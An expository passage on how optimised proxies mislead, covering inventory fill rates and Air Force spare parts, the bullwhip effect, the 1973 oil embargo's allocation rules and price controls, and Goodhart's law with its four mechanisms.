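The firm also has to define the service level. It could be the share of deliveries that arrive before the shelf is empty, or the fill rate, which is the share of requests that the firm meets immediately from stock. IBM's programs could use either measure as a target, and the two can require very different amounts of stock.

The manual compares two items that each sell 1,200 units a year. The firm buys the first item 600 units at a time and the second 100 at a time, and its forecast of demand during the delivery period is wrong by 75 units on average for both. A fill rate of 95 per cent requires a safety stock of 15 units for the first item and 120 for the second. The first item needs less because the firm has to rely on its safety stock only twice a year and is in no danger of running out for months after each delivery.

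A 95 per cent chance of not running out before each delivery would require about 154 units of safety stock for both items. With only 15 units, the first item would run out before about 44 per cent of its deliveries but would still meet 95 per cent of demand over the year. That might be acceptable for garden chairs, but much less so for a drug that patients need every day, because all of the unmet demand comes in a few bad weeks.

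### Fill rates and grounded aircraft

The fill rate is more misleading when customers need several items together. A repair shop might expect 100 broken machines, each needing nine $20 parts and one $1,000 part. If the storeroom manager has $18,000 to spend and wants the highest possible fill rate, he will buy all 900 cheap parts and none of the expensive ones. The mechanics will immediately get 900 of the 1,000 parts they ask for, a fill rate of 90 per cent, but they won't be able to finish repairing any of the machines.

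If the storeroom had spent the money on complete sets at $1,180 each, it could have bought 15. Its fill rate would have been 15 per cent, and the shop would have repaired 15 machines. The manager who achieved 90 per cent calculated correctly, because a request for a $20 part counts as much as a request for a $1,000 part, and buying cheap parts raises the fill rate at the lowest cost. Even if shortages fell evenly on all ten parts, a 90 per cent chance of having each one would give only a 35 per cent chance of having all ten.

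In the 1960s the US Air Force judged its base storerooms by fill rate, the share of requests met immediately from stock. *Alternative Measures of Supply Performance* (Brooks, Gillen and Lu, 1969), a RAND study, compares fill rate with three other measures. The first is the average number of backorders, or requests still waiting for a part, which takes account of how long people wait. Fill rate ignores waiting time, so a storeroom that never had a part on the shelf but always obtained it within three minutes would score zero despite its excellent service. The second measure is the operational rate, the probability that no request is waiting at a given moment, which does not distinguish one grounded aircraft from ten. The third is the average number of aircraft grounded for lack of parts. Brooks, Gillen and Lu proposed minimising this number because the storeroom's purpose is to keep aircraft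 ready to fly.

Analysts had ignored this measure because it isn't separable, since an extra pump is worth little to an aircraft that also lacks a valve. For 1,000 parts with ten possible stock levels each, a computer using a separable measure can take the parts one at a time and examine only 10,000 values, whereas without separability it would have to consider 10 to the power of 1,000 combinations. Brooks and colleagues partly solved this problem. They proved that some weighted sum of logarithms, which is separable, has its maximum at the same plan as the measure they wanted. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so their program started with guessed weights, found the best plan, used that plan to calculate new weights, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. They had no proof that the method would always succeed, but it did in every case they tried, and it gave the same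 answer from two extreme starting points.

They tested it on data for 488 parts of the F-101 jet fighter. For each budget, they calculated the best stock under each measure and predicted how many aircraft that stock would leave grounded.

| Money in stock | Fill rate when optimised | Grounded: fill-rate plan | Grounded: operational-rate plan | Grounded: proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 70% | 7.83 | 7.26 | 6.96 |
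| $500,000 | 90% | 7.48 | 6.83 | 6.39 |
| $750,000 | 95% | 7.01 | 6.40 | 6.03 |
| $1,000,000 | 97% | 6.82 | 6.02 | 5.73 |
| $2,000,000 | 99% | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Doubling the budget from $250,000 to $500,000 raised the fill rate from 70 to 90 per cent but kept only about a third of an additional aircraft in service. The proposed plan left fewer aircraft grounded with $500,000 than the fill-rate plan did with $1.25 million. At $2 million the plans were almost equally good, because there was enough money to stock plenty of everything. A poor measure therefore did the most damage when money was short and managers most needed guidance.

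The proposed plan saved money by stocking fewer kinds of part. With $500,000, it stocked half of the 488 kinds, compared with 72 per cent under the fill-rate plan, and held more of the expensive parts that aircraft often needed. It relied on cannibalisation for the rest, with mechanics taking working parts from aircraft that were already grounded. The prediction assumes that mechanics always do this and that they concentrate the missing parts on as few aircraft as possible. The new measure is a much closer proxy than fill rate, but it still leaves out the cost of mechanics' time and of parts damaged in the process. If swapping parts is slow, some of the plan's advantage disappears. The results are also predictions rather than counts from a real base, and the paper describes its conclusions as tentative.

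They advised against putting a dollar value on a grounded aircraft, which would serve as a shadow price and let the program choose the budget as well. Over a wide range, each extra dollar bought nearly the same improvement, so a small change in that value would greatly change the budget. If the Air Force were willing to invest $800,000 in parts to keep one more aircraft flying, it should hold about $750,000 of stock. At $1,050,000, it should hold about $1.5 million. A rise of less than a third in the value of an aircraft would double the stock, and nobody could estimate that value to within a third. They recommended fixing the budget and minimising the number of grounded aircraft, or fixing the number and minimising the cost. This has the same weakness as IBM's service levels, since somebody still has to choose the budget, but that person can at least see what the choice involves.

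### Whose request counts

Cheap items raised a different problem, which was whether to count the items or the requests left unfilled. Suppose a depot can fill either one customer's request for 50 bolts or ten customers' requests for one bolt each. Filling the large request leaves ten bolts and ten requests on backorder, while filling the small ones leaves 50 bolts but only one request. Decision Systems' *A Study of the Cost-Effectiveness of Inventory Management Policies* (1977) examined the formulas that the Air Force used for such items. One version minimised the number of items on backorder and another minimised the number of requests, and they produced different stocks.

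The Air Force had settled on a compromise that weighted each item by the square root of its average requisition size. Analysts had found that this did fairly well on both measures, though it was not the best on either. The choice was practical and had no deeper justification. Under both measures, a bolt that holds down an ejector seat counts the same as one that holds a shelf. The formulas included a factor for how essential each item was, but the Air Force used it for the square root.

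The study also shows how weak the data for such refinements can be. Decision Systems looked at several hundred items from earlier years and found serious contradictions in the records for more than 30 per cent of them. Some records showed a request for zero units, and others showed units demanded but no request. The Air Force corrected its recording system in 1976, which left the analysts with three months of usable data on the size of requests. In those three months, about 84 per cent of the 78,436 items at the Sacramento depot had no demand, so estimates of the typical request size were necessarily poor.

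### Small changes in sales, large changes in orders

A stock policy that suits one firm can also harm its suppliers. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each try to hold twice as much stock as they sold last week. Customer demand then rises from 100 units a week to 110.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
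| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In the second week the shop orders 110 units to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler takes this order for 130 as the new level of sales and orders 190, which includes 60 to raise its own stock. The factory does the same and makes 370 units, then makes none in the third week. Production swings this much even though sales rose only once, by 10 per cent, and each firm correctly followed its stock rule.

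Much of the swing arises because each firm sees only its own customer's orders. If all three could see the shop's sales, and held stock equal to two weeks of those sales, the factory's output would peak at 170 instead of 370. Quantity discounts make the swing worse. In IBM's example, the firm that buys 144 units at a time goes more than two years between orders, although its customers buy about five units every month.

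Business schools teach this pattern, known as the bullwhip effect, with a game in which four players run a beer retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each player sees only the orders from the next player along. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from then on. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. John Sterman, of MIT, reported in 1989 that teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a well-tuned ordering rule. Players tended to forget the beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered it again.

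The players were supposed to minimise the whole team's costs, so in principle they had the right objective. They failed to achieve it because they couldn't see the whole chain and misjudged the delays, so his result isn't quite an example of harmful suboptimisation. Firms in a real supply chain have the same difficulties and also have separate profits to look after, but their buyers are more experienced than first-time players. The mechanism is real, but a long supply chain doesn't guarantee a large swing. In a 2007 study of monthly figures for American industries, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt found the effect among wholesalers, but not generally among retailers or in most manufacturing industries. Many manufacturers smooth their production because they can see a seasonal peak coming. Industry totals can also hide swings at individual firms, because one firm's large order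 may fall in the same month as another's small one.

### When demand exceeds the plan

Every stock level in this section depends on a forecast of ordinary conditions. Hamming's *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997) also gives a rule for what happens outside those conditions: "The closer you meet specifications the worse the performance will be when overloaded." A bridge trimmed to carry exactly its specified load collapses sooner when traffic exceeds that load, and a telephone exchange built for exactly its maximum traffic begins to fail as soon as calls go slightly above it. Hamming concluded that a good design usually lets performance decline gradually under overload.

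Some invented figures show why a small margin of spare capacity matters. A factory normally sells 100 units a week, and demand rises to 120 for 20 weeks before returning to normal. If the factory can make at most 105 a week, it falls behind by 15 a week and owes its customers 300 units by the end. It then has only five units a week to spare, so it needs another 60 weeks to catch up. A factory able to make 110 would owe 200 units and catch up in 20 weeks. The extra capacity of five units a week would look like waste in a normal year, but here it cuts the period of shortage from 80 weeks to 40. A starting stock of 300 units would have prevented the shortage even at 105 a week.

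The assumptions behind standard stock formulas hide this risk. Brooks and colleagues assumed that demand for a part has the same distribution every month, that delivery time doesn't depend on demand, and that shortages of different parts are independent. In a war, all three assumptions would probably fail together. Aircraft would fly more and need more parts of every kind, and deliveries would slow because every other base would want the same parts. A safety stock calculated from peacetime records could therefore be far too small in a war, even if it was exactly right for peacetime.

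A critic can take this argument too far. IBM warned that a business that tried to satisfy every possible demand would fail or go bankrupt, and a firm can't hold stock against every imaginable disaster. Extra stock also goes out of date, and it helps only if the firm happens to have stored the item that runs short. Hamming's rule is therefore a reason to check how a plan performs when demand is well above the forecast, and to compare the damage with the cost of holding a margin of extra stock, but it doesn't specify how large that margin should be.

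Even a firm that calculated the margin correctly might choose one that was too small for its customers. Suppose a supplier loses $3 of profit when it can't deliver a chip, and loses $1 on each chip left over. If demand averages 100 chips with a standard deviation of 20, it should stock 113. But if a missing chip stops a carmaker from selling a car and costs it $3,000, the right stock for the two firms together is 168. As in McKean's example of factory smoke and the neighbours' laundry, most of the cost falls outside the firm making the decision. The supplier has no reason to hold the other 55 chips unless the carmaker pays for them or writes a penalty into the contract.

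After the 2011 earthquake interrupted its supplies, Toyota required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. Most carmakers had no such reserve when the shortages of 2020 to 2022 began. Many of them cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected car sales to collapse. By the time sales recovered, chipmakers had promised the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Toyota kept its factories running through the first months of 2021 while competitors stopped production lines.

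This is weaker evidence against lean stocks than it looks, because the reserve didn't last. In August 2021 Toyota announced that it would cut its planned output for September by 40 per cent, after outbreaks of Covid-19 closed suppliers' plants in South-East Asia. The shortage lasted longer than a stock of a few months could cover. In the invented factory, a reserve of 300 units covers the extra demand for 20 weeks, but if demand stays at 120 after that, the shortage begins then. Larger stocks would have given carmakers time and probably prevented some of the early stoppages, but they couldn't have supplied the missing production. Ending the shortage required either new chip factories, which take years to build, or lower demand for chips.

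## The 1973 oil embargo: private stocks, allocation rules and the national interest

A carmaker that runs out of chips can write a penalty into its next contract with the supplier, but a country has no such contract with the companies that sell it oil. In the winter of 1973–74, Arab producers cut off their exports to the United States, and the government's rules for sharing out the remaining oil encouraged companies and drivers to do things that made the shortage worse.

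### The size of the shortfall

*The Impacts of Oil Disturbances* (Curlee, 1983) distinguishes three events that people often treat as one. Arab producers refused to sell oil to the United States from 17 October 1973 to 17 March 1974 because of its support for Israel in that autumn's war. Most of them also cut production. Meanwhile, the official price of the main Saudi crude rose from $3.01 a barrel in early October to $11.65 on 1 January 1974. The embargo would have done little on its own, because oil companies could have sent Arab oil to other countries and other countries' oil to the United States. Rerouting was not enough because output outside the communist countries fell by 9.5 per cent between September and November.

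Curlee's monthly figures show what reached the American market.

| Thousand barrels a day | September 1973 | January 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of crude oil | 3,615 | 2,171 | −1,444 |
| Imports of refined products | 2,575 | 2,811 | +236 |
| Crude from American wells | 9,149 | 9,061 | −88 |
| Total | 15,339 | 14,043 | −1,296 |

The total fell by about 8 per cent. Arab countries had supplied about 1.3 million barrels a day, and about 98 per cent of that stopped. Iran nearly doubled its shipments of crude, but Venezuela, Canada and Nigeria sent less, so non-Arab suppliers as a group replaced none of the lost crude. American wells had little spare capacity, and price controls gave their owners little reason to pump more. The worst of the shortage was over quickly, and by May 1974 imports were higher than before the embargo.

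Companies could also have drawn on their stocks to replace some of the missing oil, but they drew less than in a normal winter. Between October and April their stocks of refined products fell by 60 million barrels, half as much as in the same months a year earlier. In April 1974 they held about 55 million barrels more of crude and products than in April 1973, enough to cover the January fall in imports for six weeks. Gasoline stocks grew between October and February, as they had the winter before, although drivers were queuing for gasoline.

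This doesn't prove that the companies hoarded. Stocks in the spring of 1973 were unusually low. Measured against April 1972 instead, the companies' stocks of refined products had grown by only about 18 million barrels. Nobody knew in January that the embargo would end in March. If it had lasted a year, a company that had emptied its tanks in the first winter would have served its customers badly.

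People sometimes attribute figures from the 1978–79 oil crisis to the 1973 embargo. Iran stopped exporting oil in late December 1978, during its revolution, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, estimated the effect on the United States in *Iranian Oil Cutoff* (1979). It put the gross loss in early 1979 at about 1.1 million barrels a day. Oil from other countries and reduced sales to third parties offset about 500,000 of that. Domestic production also fell by 370,000 barrels a day between October and January, compared with 226,000 the previous winter. GAO found no evidence that the stocks of 19 large companies were above normal operating levels.

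Whether companies appeared to be hoarding crude in early 1979 depended on which stocks were counted. GAO counted all the crude that the 19 companies owned, including oil at sea, and found that stocks fell by 31.9 million barrels in the first three months of the year. The Department of Energy counted only oil already in the country, and its figures showed a rise of 6 million barrels between the end of January and the end of March.

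### Why a company keeps too little

Suppose a barrel of oil costs $5, storing it for a year costs $1, and there is a one in ten chance of a cutoff in that time. If no cutoff comes, the owner sells the barrel for $5 and loses the $1 spent on storage. The value of keeping one more barrel therefore depends on what that barrel is worth during a cutoff.

| Value of the barrel in a cutoff | Expected gain from keeping it |
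|---|---|
| $5, the controlled price | −$1.00 |
| $12, the price in a free market | −$0.30 |
| $25, the loss to the whole country without it | +$1.00 |

A company would not keep the barrel in either of the first two cases, although the country would be better off if it did. Price control causes the gap between $5 and $12. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, point out that a ceiling set at the summer price removes the incentive to store oil for the winter. Without the ceiling, a company would at least earn more for stored oil when buyers needed it most.

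The gap between $12 and $25 would remain in a free market. It includes the wages of people whose factory closes for lack of fuel, and the losses of shops where they would have spent them. It also includes savings on imports. If a country buys 6 million barrels a day at $10, and selling oil from storage lowers the price by 1 per cent, the country saves $600,000 a day. The company that sold the stored oil gets none of this saving, and receives slightly less for its own oil.

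The $25 is a shortage cost, and it is even harder to estimate for a country than for a shop. With a one in ten chance of a cutoff, the extra barrel is worth keeping if its value in a cutoff is above $15. With a one in twenty chance, the figure rises to $25. So two analysts who agree on the economics can disagree about whether to keep extra stock if they have different views of Middle Eastern politics.

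In December 1975 Congress authorised a Strategic Petroleum Reserve of up to a billion barrels, and in 1977 the government began storing oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico. The government could pay to store oil that no company had a reason to store. But companies owned far more oil than the reserve contained. If they bought the government's oil in a crisis and put it in their own tanks, the release would not help anyone who needed fuel.

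*Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* (1986), a study in *Management Science*, tested this by adding companies' stock decisions to a model of the world oil market and linking that to a model of the American economy. In the simulations, private stocks grew substantially during a disruption because owners expected prices to rise further, whereas a country needs stocks to be drawn down in an emergency. But companies did not absorb the oil that the government released. The release lowered prices, which slightly weakened the incentive to build up stocks.

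The study presents this result as tentative support for the view that the reserve would work. The result comes from simulations of what companies do once a crisis has begun. A company that expects the government to sell oil cheaply in the next crisis may also store less in quiet years, which would cancel part of the benefit. Officials also have to be willing to release the oil, and they can always argue, as a company could have in January 1974, that they should wait in case things get worse.

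### Sharing by past purchases

Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act in November 1973. According to Curlee, its aims included protecting public health, maintaining farming, preserving competition, distributing oil fairly among regions, and promoting economic efficiency with minimal interference in the market. Officials couldn't pursue all of these aims at once, and had to turn them into rules that suppliers could follow.

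The regulations of January 1974 entitled each gasoline buyer to a share of what it had bought in the same month of 1972. By the end of the decade, according to GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980), a supplier had to keep selling to its customers from the base period. It set aside 5 per cent of its supplies for states to use in hardship cases, met the needs of priority users such as farmers and the armed forces, and divided the rest among its other customers in proportion to their past purchases. It generally had to supply the same fraction of past purchases nationwide.

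Suppose a supplier sold 100 units in the base month, 10 to priority users and 45 to ordinary customers in each of two towns. It now has 91 units. It sets aside 4.55 and priority users take 12, which leaves 74.45 for ordinary customers who used to buy 90. Each town gets about 37 units, or 83 per cent of its past purchases, so a 9 per cent shortage leads to a 17 per cent cut for ordinary drivers.

But suppose that one town is a growing suburb that now needs 54 units, and the other is a resort that needs only 36 because people have cancelled their holidays. The resort gets slightly more than it can use, and the suburb is short by 31 per cent. The suburb is still short by nearly a quarter even if the state gives it the whole set-aside. Past purchases were a proxy for present need, and the crisis had made them a less accurate one by changing where people drove.

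Something like this happened in early 1974. The historian Daniel Yergin, quoted by Albrecht and colleagues, wrote that cities ran short of gasoline while holiday areas had plenty, and "the only shortage was of tourists." In 1979, TIME's *Why allocations don't work* made the same complaint, blaming the federal rules because drivers queued for hours in New York while the town of What Cheer, Iowa, had ample supplies.

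Such a rule also affects what people buy later. A dealer who expects the government to move the base period forward has a reason to take his full allotment now, even if he does not need it, because his purchases this year may determine his share in the next shortage.

### Sharing crude among refineries

The government had a separate rule for crude oil. Under the programme that took effect on 1 February 1974, every refinery was supposed to have enough crude to run at 76 per cent of capacity, according to TIME's *Facing the Shortage Alone*. Companies with more had to sell the excess at controlled prices to competitors with less. Officials wanted to protect small refiners that had no oil wells and to keep production steady around the country.

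The rule weakened the incentive to import, both for refiners that had to sell crude and for those entitled to buy it. Suppose two refiners can each process 100 barrels a day, and the first has 90 barrels of crude while the second has 62. The first must sell the second 14 barrels at $7.50 each. Ten of the first refiner's barrels are imported at $12 each. If it stops importing them, it will have 80 barrels, sell only four and still run its refinery at 76 per cent. It avoids a loss of $45 a day, and the second refiner gets ten fewer barrels. The second refiner could import the oil itself, but it would not want to pay $12 a barrel when the rule entitles it to buy at $7.50. Each refiner's decision makes sense for its own finances, but together they reduce the country's supply by ten barrels a day.

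TIME reported that many small and medium-sized refiners stopped bidding for foreign crude, which cost up to $20 a barrel, once they thought they could buy it at home for $7 or $8. Officials at the Federal Energy Office believed the large companies had reduced their imports too. A Phillips Petroleum spokesman said several were holding back imports because of the rule, and Gulf Oil sued the government over it. Officials privately called the plan an "unmitigated disaster", and William Simon, the head of the office, asked Congress to suspend it for 90 days. One proposed revision would have let only refineries with an output of up to 30,000 barrels a day buy crude under the plan, forcing the large independents to import again.

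The import figures are weaker evidence against the rule. Crude imports had already fallen by 40 per cent before it took effect, and they rose by 11 per cent in February and again in March. Companies may have cut their January orders because they knew the rule was coming, and imports might have recovered faster without it. But the evidence that it reduced imports consists mostly of claims by officials and oil companies, and the large companies wanted it abolished. Alan Greenspan, then an economist advising TIME, thought price was the main reason for the low imports. Oil already at sea could fetch much more in Europe or Japan than at controlled American prices, and he saw considerable evidence that companies had diverted cargoes there.

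### What the queues cost

When the legal price of gasoline is too low to match demand with supply, drivers have to queue. Suppose the price is 20 cents a gallon below the level that would balance the two. A driver who buys 10 gallons saves $2, so people keep joining the queue until the time they lose by waiting is worth about $2 to them. Neither the station owner nor anyone else gains what the drivers lose by waiting.

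Drivers can respond by buying more on each visit, because the wait is the same however much they buy, like a firm's fixed cost of placing an order. This helps a driver who does it alone, but if everyone buys 15 gallons, each visit saves $3 and the queue lengthens until the time spent waiting is worth $3. Drivers are then no better off per gallon, and they also have to store the extra fuel. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, estimated that the cost of competing for price-controlled gasoline was 116 per cent of the money that the controls transferred from sellers to buyers. On that estimate, buyers as a group would have been better off paying the higher price.

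People at the time also complained about drivers who topped up tanks that were nearly full. These drivers bought less per visit, not more, but their behaviour was just as understandable if they feared that the station would be closed the next day. Like the companies in the 1986 simulations, they were building up private stocks during a disruption. If 100 million drivers each kept an extra five gallons in the tank, they would take about 12 million barrels from the stations, equal to ten days of the January shortfall in imports. Drivers would eventually use this gasoline, but they would take it when stations could least spare it, and their extra visits would lengthen the queues.

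Queues also did harm because they were longer in some places than others. *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets* (Frech and Lee, 1987) estimated the cost of dividing gasoline badly between markets, including urban and rural California, where city drivers waited longer. If waiting adds 30 cents to the cost of a gallon in the city and 10 cents in the country, moving one gallon from the country to the city is worth 20 cents. A firm can use the same test of equal returns at the margin to divide trucks between departments.

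Albrecht and colleagues argue that such differences can become extreme. Under a price ceiling, a supplier gets the same price per gallon everywhere, so the most profitable plan is to fully supply the towns that are cheapest to reach and leave the most expensive ones with nothing. A one-cent difference in delivery costs can decide which towns go without. The supplier's problem is a linear program, so its best plan can change as suddenly as the pump workshop's did. With free prices, buyers in the towns without fuel would bid more and draw supplies back.

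Suppose each of ten towns wants 100 units of oil and the country is 90 units short. In each town, the first missing unit is worth $1 more to buyers than its price, the second $2 more, and so on. If every town goes short by nine units, the total loss is $450. If one town bears the whole shortage, the same 90 missing units cause a loss of $4,095.

In February 1974, when the national shortfall was about 9 per cent, more than 90 per cent of the stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems. Economists usually measure the loss from a price ceiling by the sales that no longer take place, assuming that the remaining supply goes to the people who value it most. Albrecht and colleagues estimated that poor distribution caused an additional loss of between one and nine times that amount.

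The range is wide because nobody knows how much drivers in the worst places would have paid. The survey is also a rough guide to how gasoline was distributed, because it counted a station that limited each customer to a few gallons the same as an empty one. Suppliers also couldn't send gasoline wherever delivery was cheapest, because the allocation rules tied them to their old customers. Those rules alone could have produced much of the same pattern. So the estimate is better evidence that the distribution was costly than that suppliers' indifference caused it.

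### The case against price controls

Many economists blame the controls for the queues. President Nixon had frozen prices in August 1971, and controls on oil outlasted most of the others. Under the act of 1973, oil from existing wells sold for about $5.25 a barrel, while the main Saudi crude cost about $9.60 in January 1974. Curlee reports a general view that price controls discouraged domestic production and encouraged consumption, and so increased imports. He adds that most people who had studied the allocation act thought it had made the disruption worse.

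The best comparison comes from 1979, when the government had lifted controls on some oil products but not on gasoline. Erfle, Pound and Kalt (1981), in *U.S. Markets During World Oil Supply Crises*, found that only gasoline ran short. They also found that large companies kept even uncontrolled prices below the market level for fear of political attack, while smaller firms charged more, which allowed those markets to clear. This strongly supports the view that price controls caused the 1979 shortage, although gasoline differs from heating oil in its seasonal demand and its customers. There is no such domestic comparison for 1973–74.

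Economists also disagreed about how much the controls on crude had lowered prices at the pump. Curlee reports that Phelps and Smith concluded in 1977 that the controls had not lowered them, because the price of imported crude determined the price of refined products. A year later, Cox and Wright found that the controls had lowered pump prices significantly. The queues of 1974 are hard to explain unless something was keeping the price of gasoline down, but that could have been the separate price ceiling on gasoline.

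Price controls explain why drivers queued instead of paying more, and partly explain why there was little incentive to store and import oil. The world had less oil because of the production cuts, which would have hurt the United States under any rules. The allocation rules made the queues much worse in some places. The difference between private and national stocks explains why the country had no large reserve to draw on. A reserve could have delayed the shortage, but with prices held down it would have emptied sooner, and drivers would then have queued anyway.

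Removing the controls would also have caused hardship. If a price rise of 10 per cent reduced driving by 2 per cent, prices would have had to rise by nearly half to close a gap of 9 per cent. Drivers with low incomes and long journeys to work would have suffered most. Erfle and colleagues thought the government should let prices rise and give money to people who needed help, because fairness and efficiency were separate problems. That is a good solution if the government can identify those people and pay them in time. Congress chose instead to protect them through price controls and allocation rules. Curlee concluded that the programme met various fairness aims but greatly reduced efficiency.

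### Where the computers came in

Oil companies were among the first businesses to use linear programming, and by 1973 refiners had relied on it for years to choose which crudes to process and what to make from them. A program that works with controlled prices cannot account for how much money a factory in Connecticut would lose for lack of a barrel of oil.

The companies also used computers to share out the cutback. *The Reckoning*, a chapter of Sampson's history of the oil companies, describes an Exxon system called Logics, which connected offices in New York, Houston and Tokyo. Rows of screens tracked 500 tankers moving between 65 countries. When the embargo began, the staff worked nights and weekends to divert ships, trying to obey the Arab governments, honour long-term contracts and cut every country's supplies equally. One executive recalled that they had realised this was a political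 operation, not a business one.

A computer could have quickly planned how to share the oil shortage "equally", but somebody first had to decide which way of sharing was fair. Governments had tried and failed to agree on a rule before the crisis. Japan, which had almost no oil of its own, wanted to share according to the needs of each economy, while the United States, with its large domestic production, wanted to share according to imports. Suppose one country uses 17 units of oil and imports six of them, another uses five and imports them all, and together they lose 1.1 units. If both lose the same share of their imports, the first loses 0.6 units and the second 0.5. If both lose the same share of their consumption, the first loses 0.85 and the second 0.25.

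Companies still used simple percentages to share out the shortage in 1979, and GAO found that the United States lost about 200,000 barrels a day as a result, on top of the Iranian oil it had lost. One multinational cut supplies to every subsidiary by 16 per cent. Its American subsidiary lost 101,000 barrels a day, although it had been getting only 31,000 from Iran.

None of these accounts blames computer-optimised stocks or operations for the shortage. Sampson presents Logics as the tool that made an orderly share-out possible, and GAO and Curlee discuss production, stocks, prices and regulations. Companies with no computers would have faced the same prices and rules, and could have worked out on paper that importing at $12 to sell at $7.50 would lose money. The embargo therefore illustrates the criterion problem without showing that a program caused the shortage.

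The government later built its own large optimisation model, the Project Independence Evaluation System. The new Federal Energy Administration developed it in 1974 to compare policies for reducing the country's dependence on foreign oil. Its core was a single linear program, according to the National Academies' *The National Energy Modeling System* (1992). The program minimised the total cost of producing, converting and transporting enough of each fuel to meet demand in each region. Because demand depends on price, the analysts had to run the program repeatedly. They guessed a set of prices, estimated demand, found the cheapest way to supply it, and used the shadow prices from that solution as the next guess.

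In a small example, demand is 120 − 10p units at a price of p dollars, and the last of q units costs 2 + q/20 dollars to supply. A guess of $4 gives a demand of 80 units, the last of which costs $6. Using $6 as the next price gives a demand of 60 units and a cost of $5, and the next two rounds give costs of $5.50 and $5.25. The price settles at about $5.33, where people want to buy about 67 units and the cost of supplying the last one equals the price.

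The model covered 14 oil-producing regions, seven refining regions and nine regions of demand, with crude at $4, $7, $11 or $15 a barrel. GAO's *Review Of The 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System*, published in 1976, praised the model as an innovative framework built under severe time pressure, but found serious problems. The teams supplying the data estimated how much fuel the country could produce, not how much it would. The oil team's tests showed that reasonable changes in assumptions such as financing costs could change projected production by 10 to 40 per cent. The model also assumed that the most expensive unit produced would set the market price, although OPEC had generally been setting it. GAO couldn't measure how much these problems affected the results, because the documentation was too poor for its staff to test the model independently.

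The objective was a strange fit for a project prompted by an embargo. *PIES Integrating Model*, a technical appendix on the linear program, describes the forecast as a snapshot of an average day 5 to 15 years ahead, which doesn't represent conditions during an embargo. A program that minimises ordinary cost will choose an imported barrel at $7 over a domestic one at $8, however likely the imports are to stop. A separate group estimated the cost of vulnerability to embargoes, and other models assessed the international effects after the program had found its solution. To include the risk in the program itself, the analysts could have used either of the workshop's two methods for its repair kits. They could have limited imports or, if somebody could price the risk of another embargo, added a charge to each imported barrel.

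## Why a proxy fails when it is optimised

The storeroom's fill rate, each dealer's gasoline purchases in 1972 and the ordinary cost of energy all seemed reasonable measures when people adopted them, and they worked well enough for comparing typical plans in normal conditions. But an optimising program searches a very large number of plans for the one with the best score, which is rarely a typical plan.

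Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, met this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s the Bank tried to control the money supply through interest rates, relying on a relationship that economists had estimated from earlier years, but the relationship broke down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He considered this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but others turned it into Goodhart's law.

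Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, in which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her version is easier to remember but stronger than the original, since Goodhart wrote only that regularities tend to collapse. Neither version explains why this happens or how much harm it does.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people had been calling "Goodhart's law". The basketball and umbrella examples below come from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents.

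| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe part of their height to lucky errors | A coach picks players by height alone, and they play less well than their height suggests |
| Extremal | Proxy and goal are related differently at extreme values | Above its design limit a wind gauge reads too low, so its readings no longer predict damage |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, because the two were correlated for some other reason | A farmer carries an umbrella to make it rain |
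| Adversarial | People with aims of their own manipulate the proxy | A government pays for dead cobras, and people breed cobras |

The cobra story is set in colonial India and may not be true. Several mechanisms can operate at once. The storeroom that filled its shelves with $20 parts is closest to the extremal mechanism, because a higher fill rate probably did mean more working machines among ordinary storerooms. A gasoline dealer who took more than he needed to protect his share in the next shortage was manipulating the proxy.

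The remedy depends on the mechanism. The coach can watch the players as well as measure them, but a more accurate count of dead cobras would only make the breeders' payments more reliable. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failures tend to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. This order is plausible for a computer searching a fixed set of options, but less so where people are involved, since a bounty can attract breeders in its first week.

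Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat. Both can be right, because how much the recommended cure helps depends on the kind of error. The cure is a Bayes estimate, which adjusts each score towards the values that are typical of the goal. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measuring device adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. Taking the top half by raw score selects the options to which the device added 10, and their average true value is 0. A score of 10.5 is almost certainly a true value of 0.5 with 10 added, so the Bayes estimate for that option is about 0.5. The top half by Bayes estimate has an average true value of 0.8. But the cure requires knowing how the errors behave, and when they are ordinary random noise, it usually makes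 expectations more realistic without identifying a better option.

### A good that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail when every measurement is exact. Suppose someone divides a budget of 10 between two goods, a and b. The true value is √a + √b, but the proxy counts only a.

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
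| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

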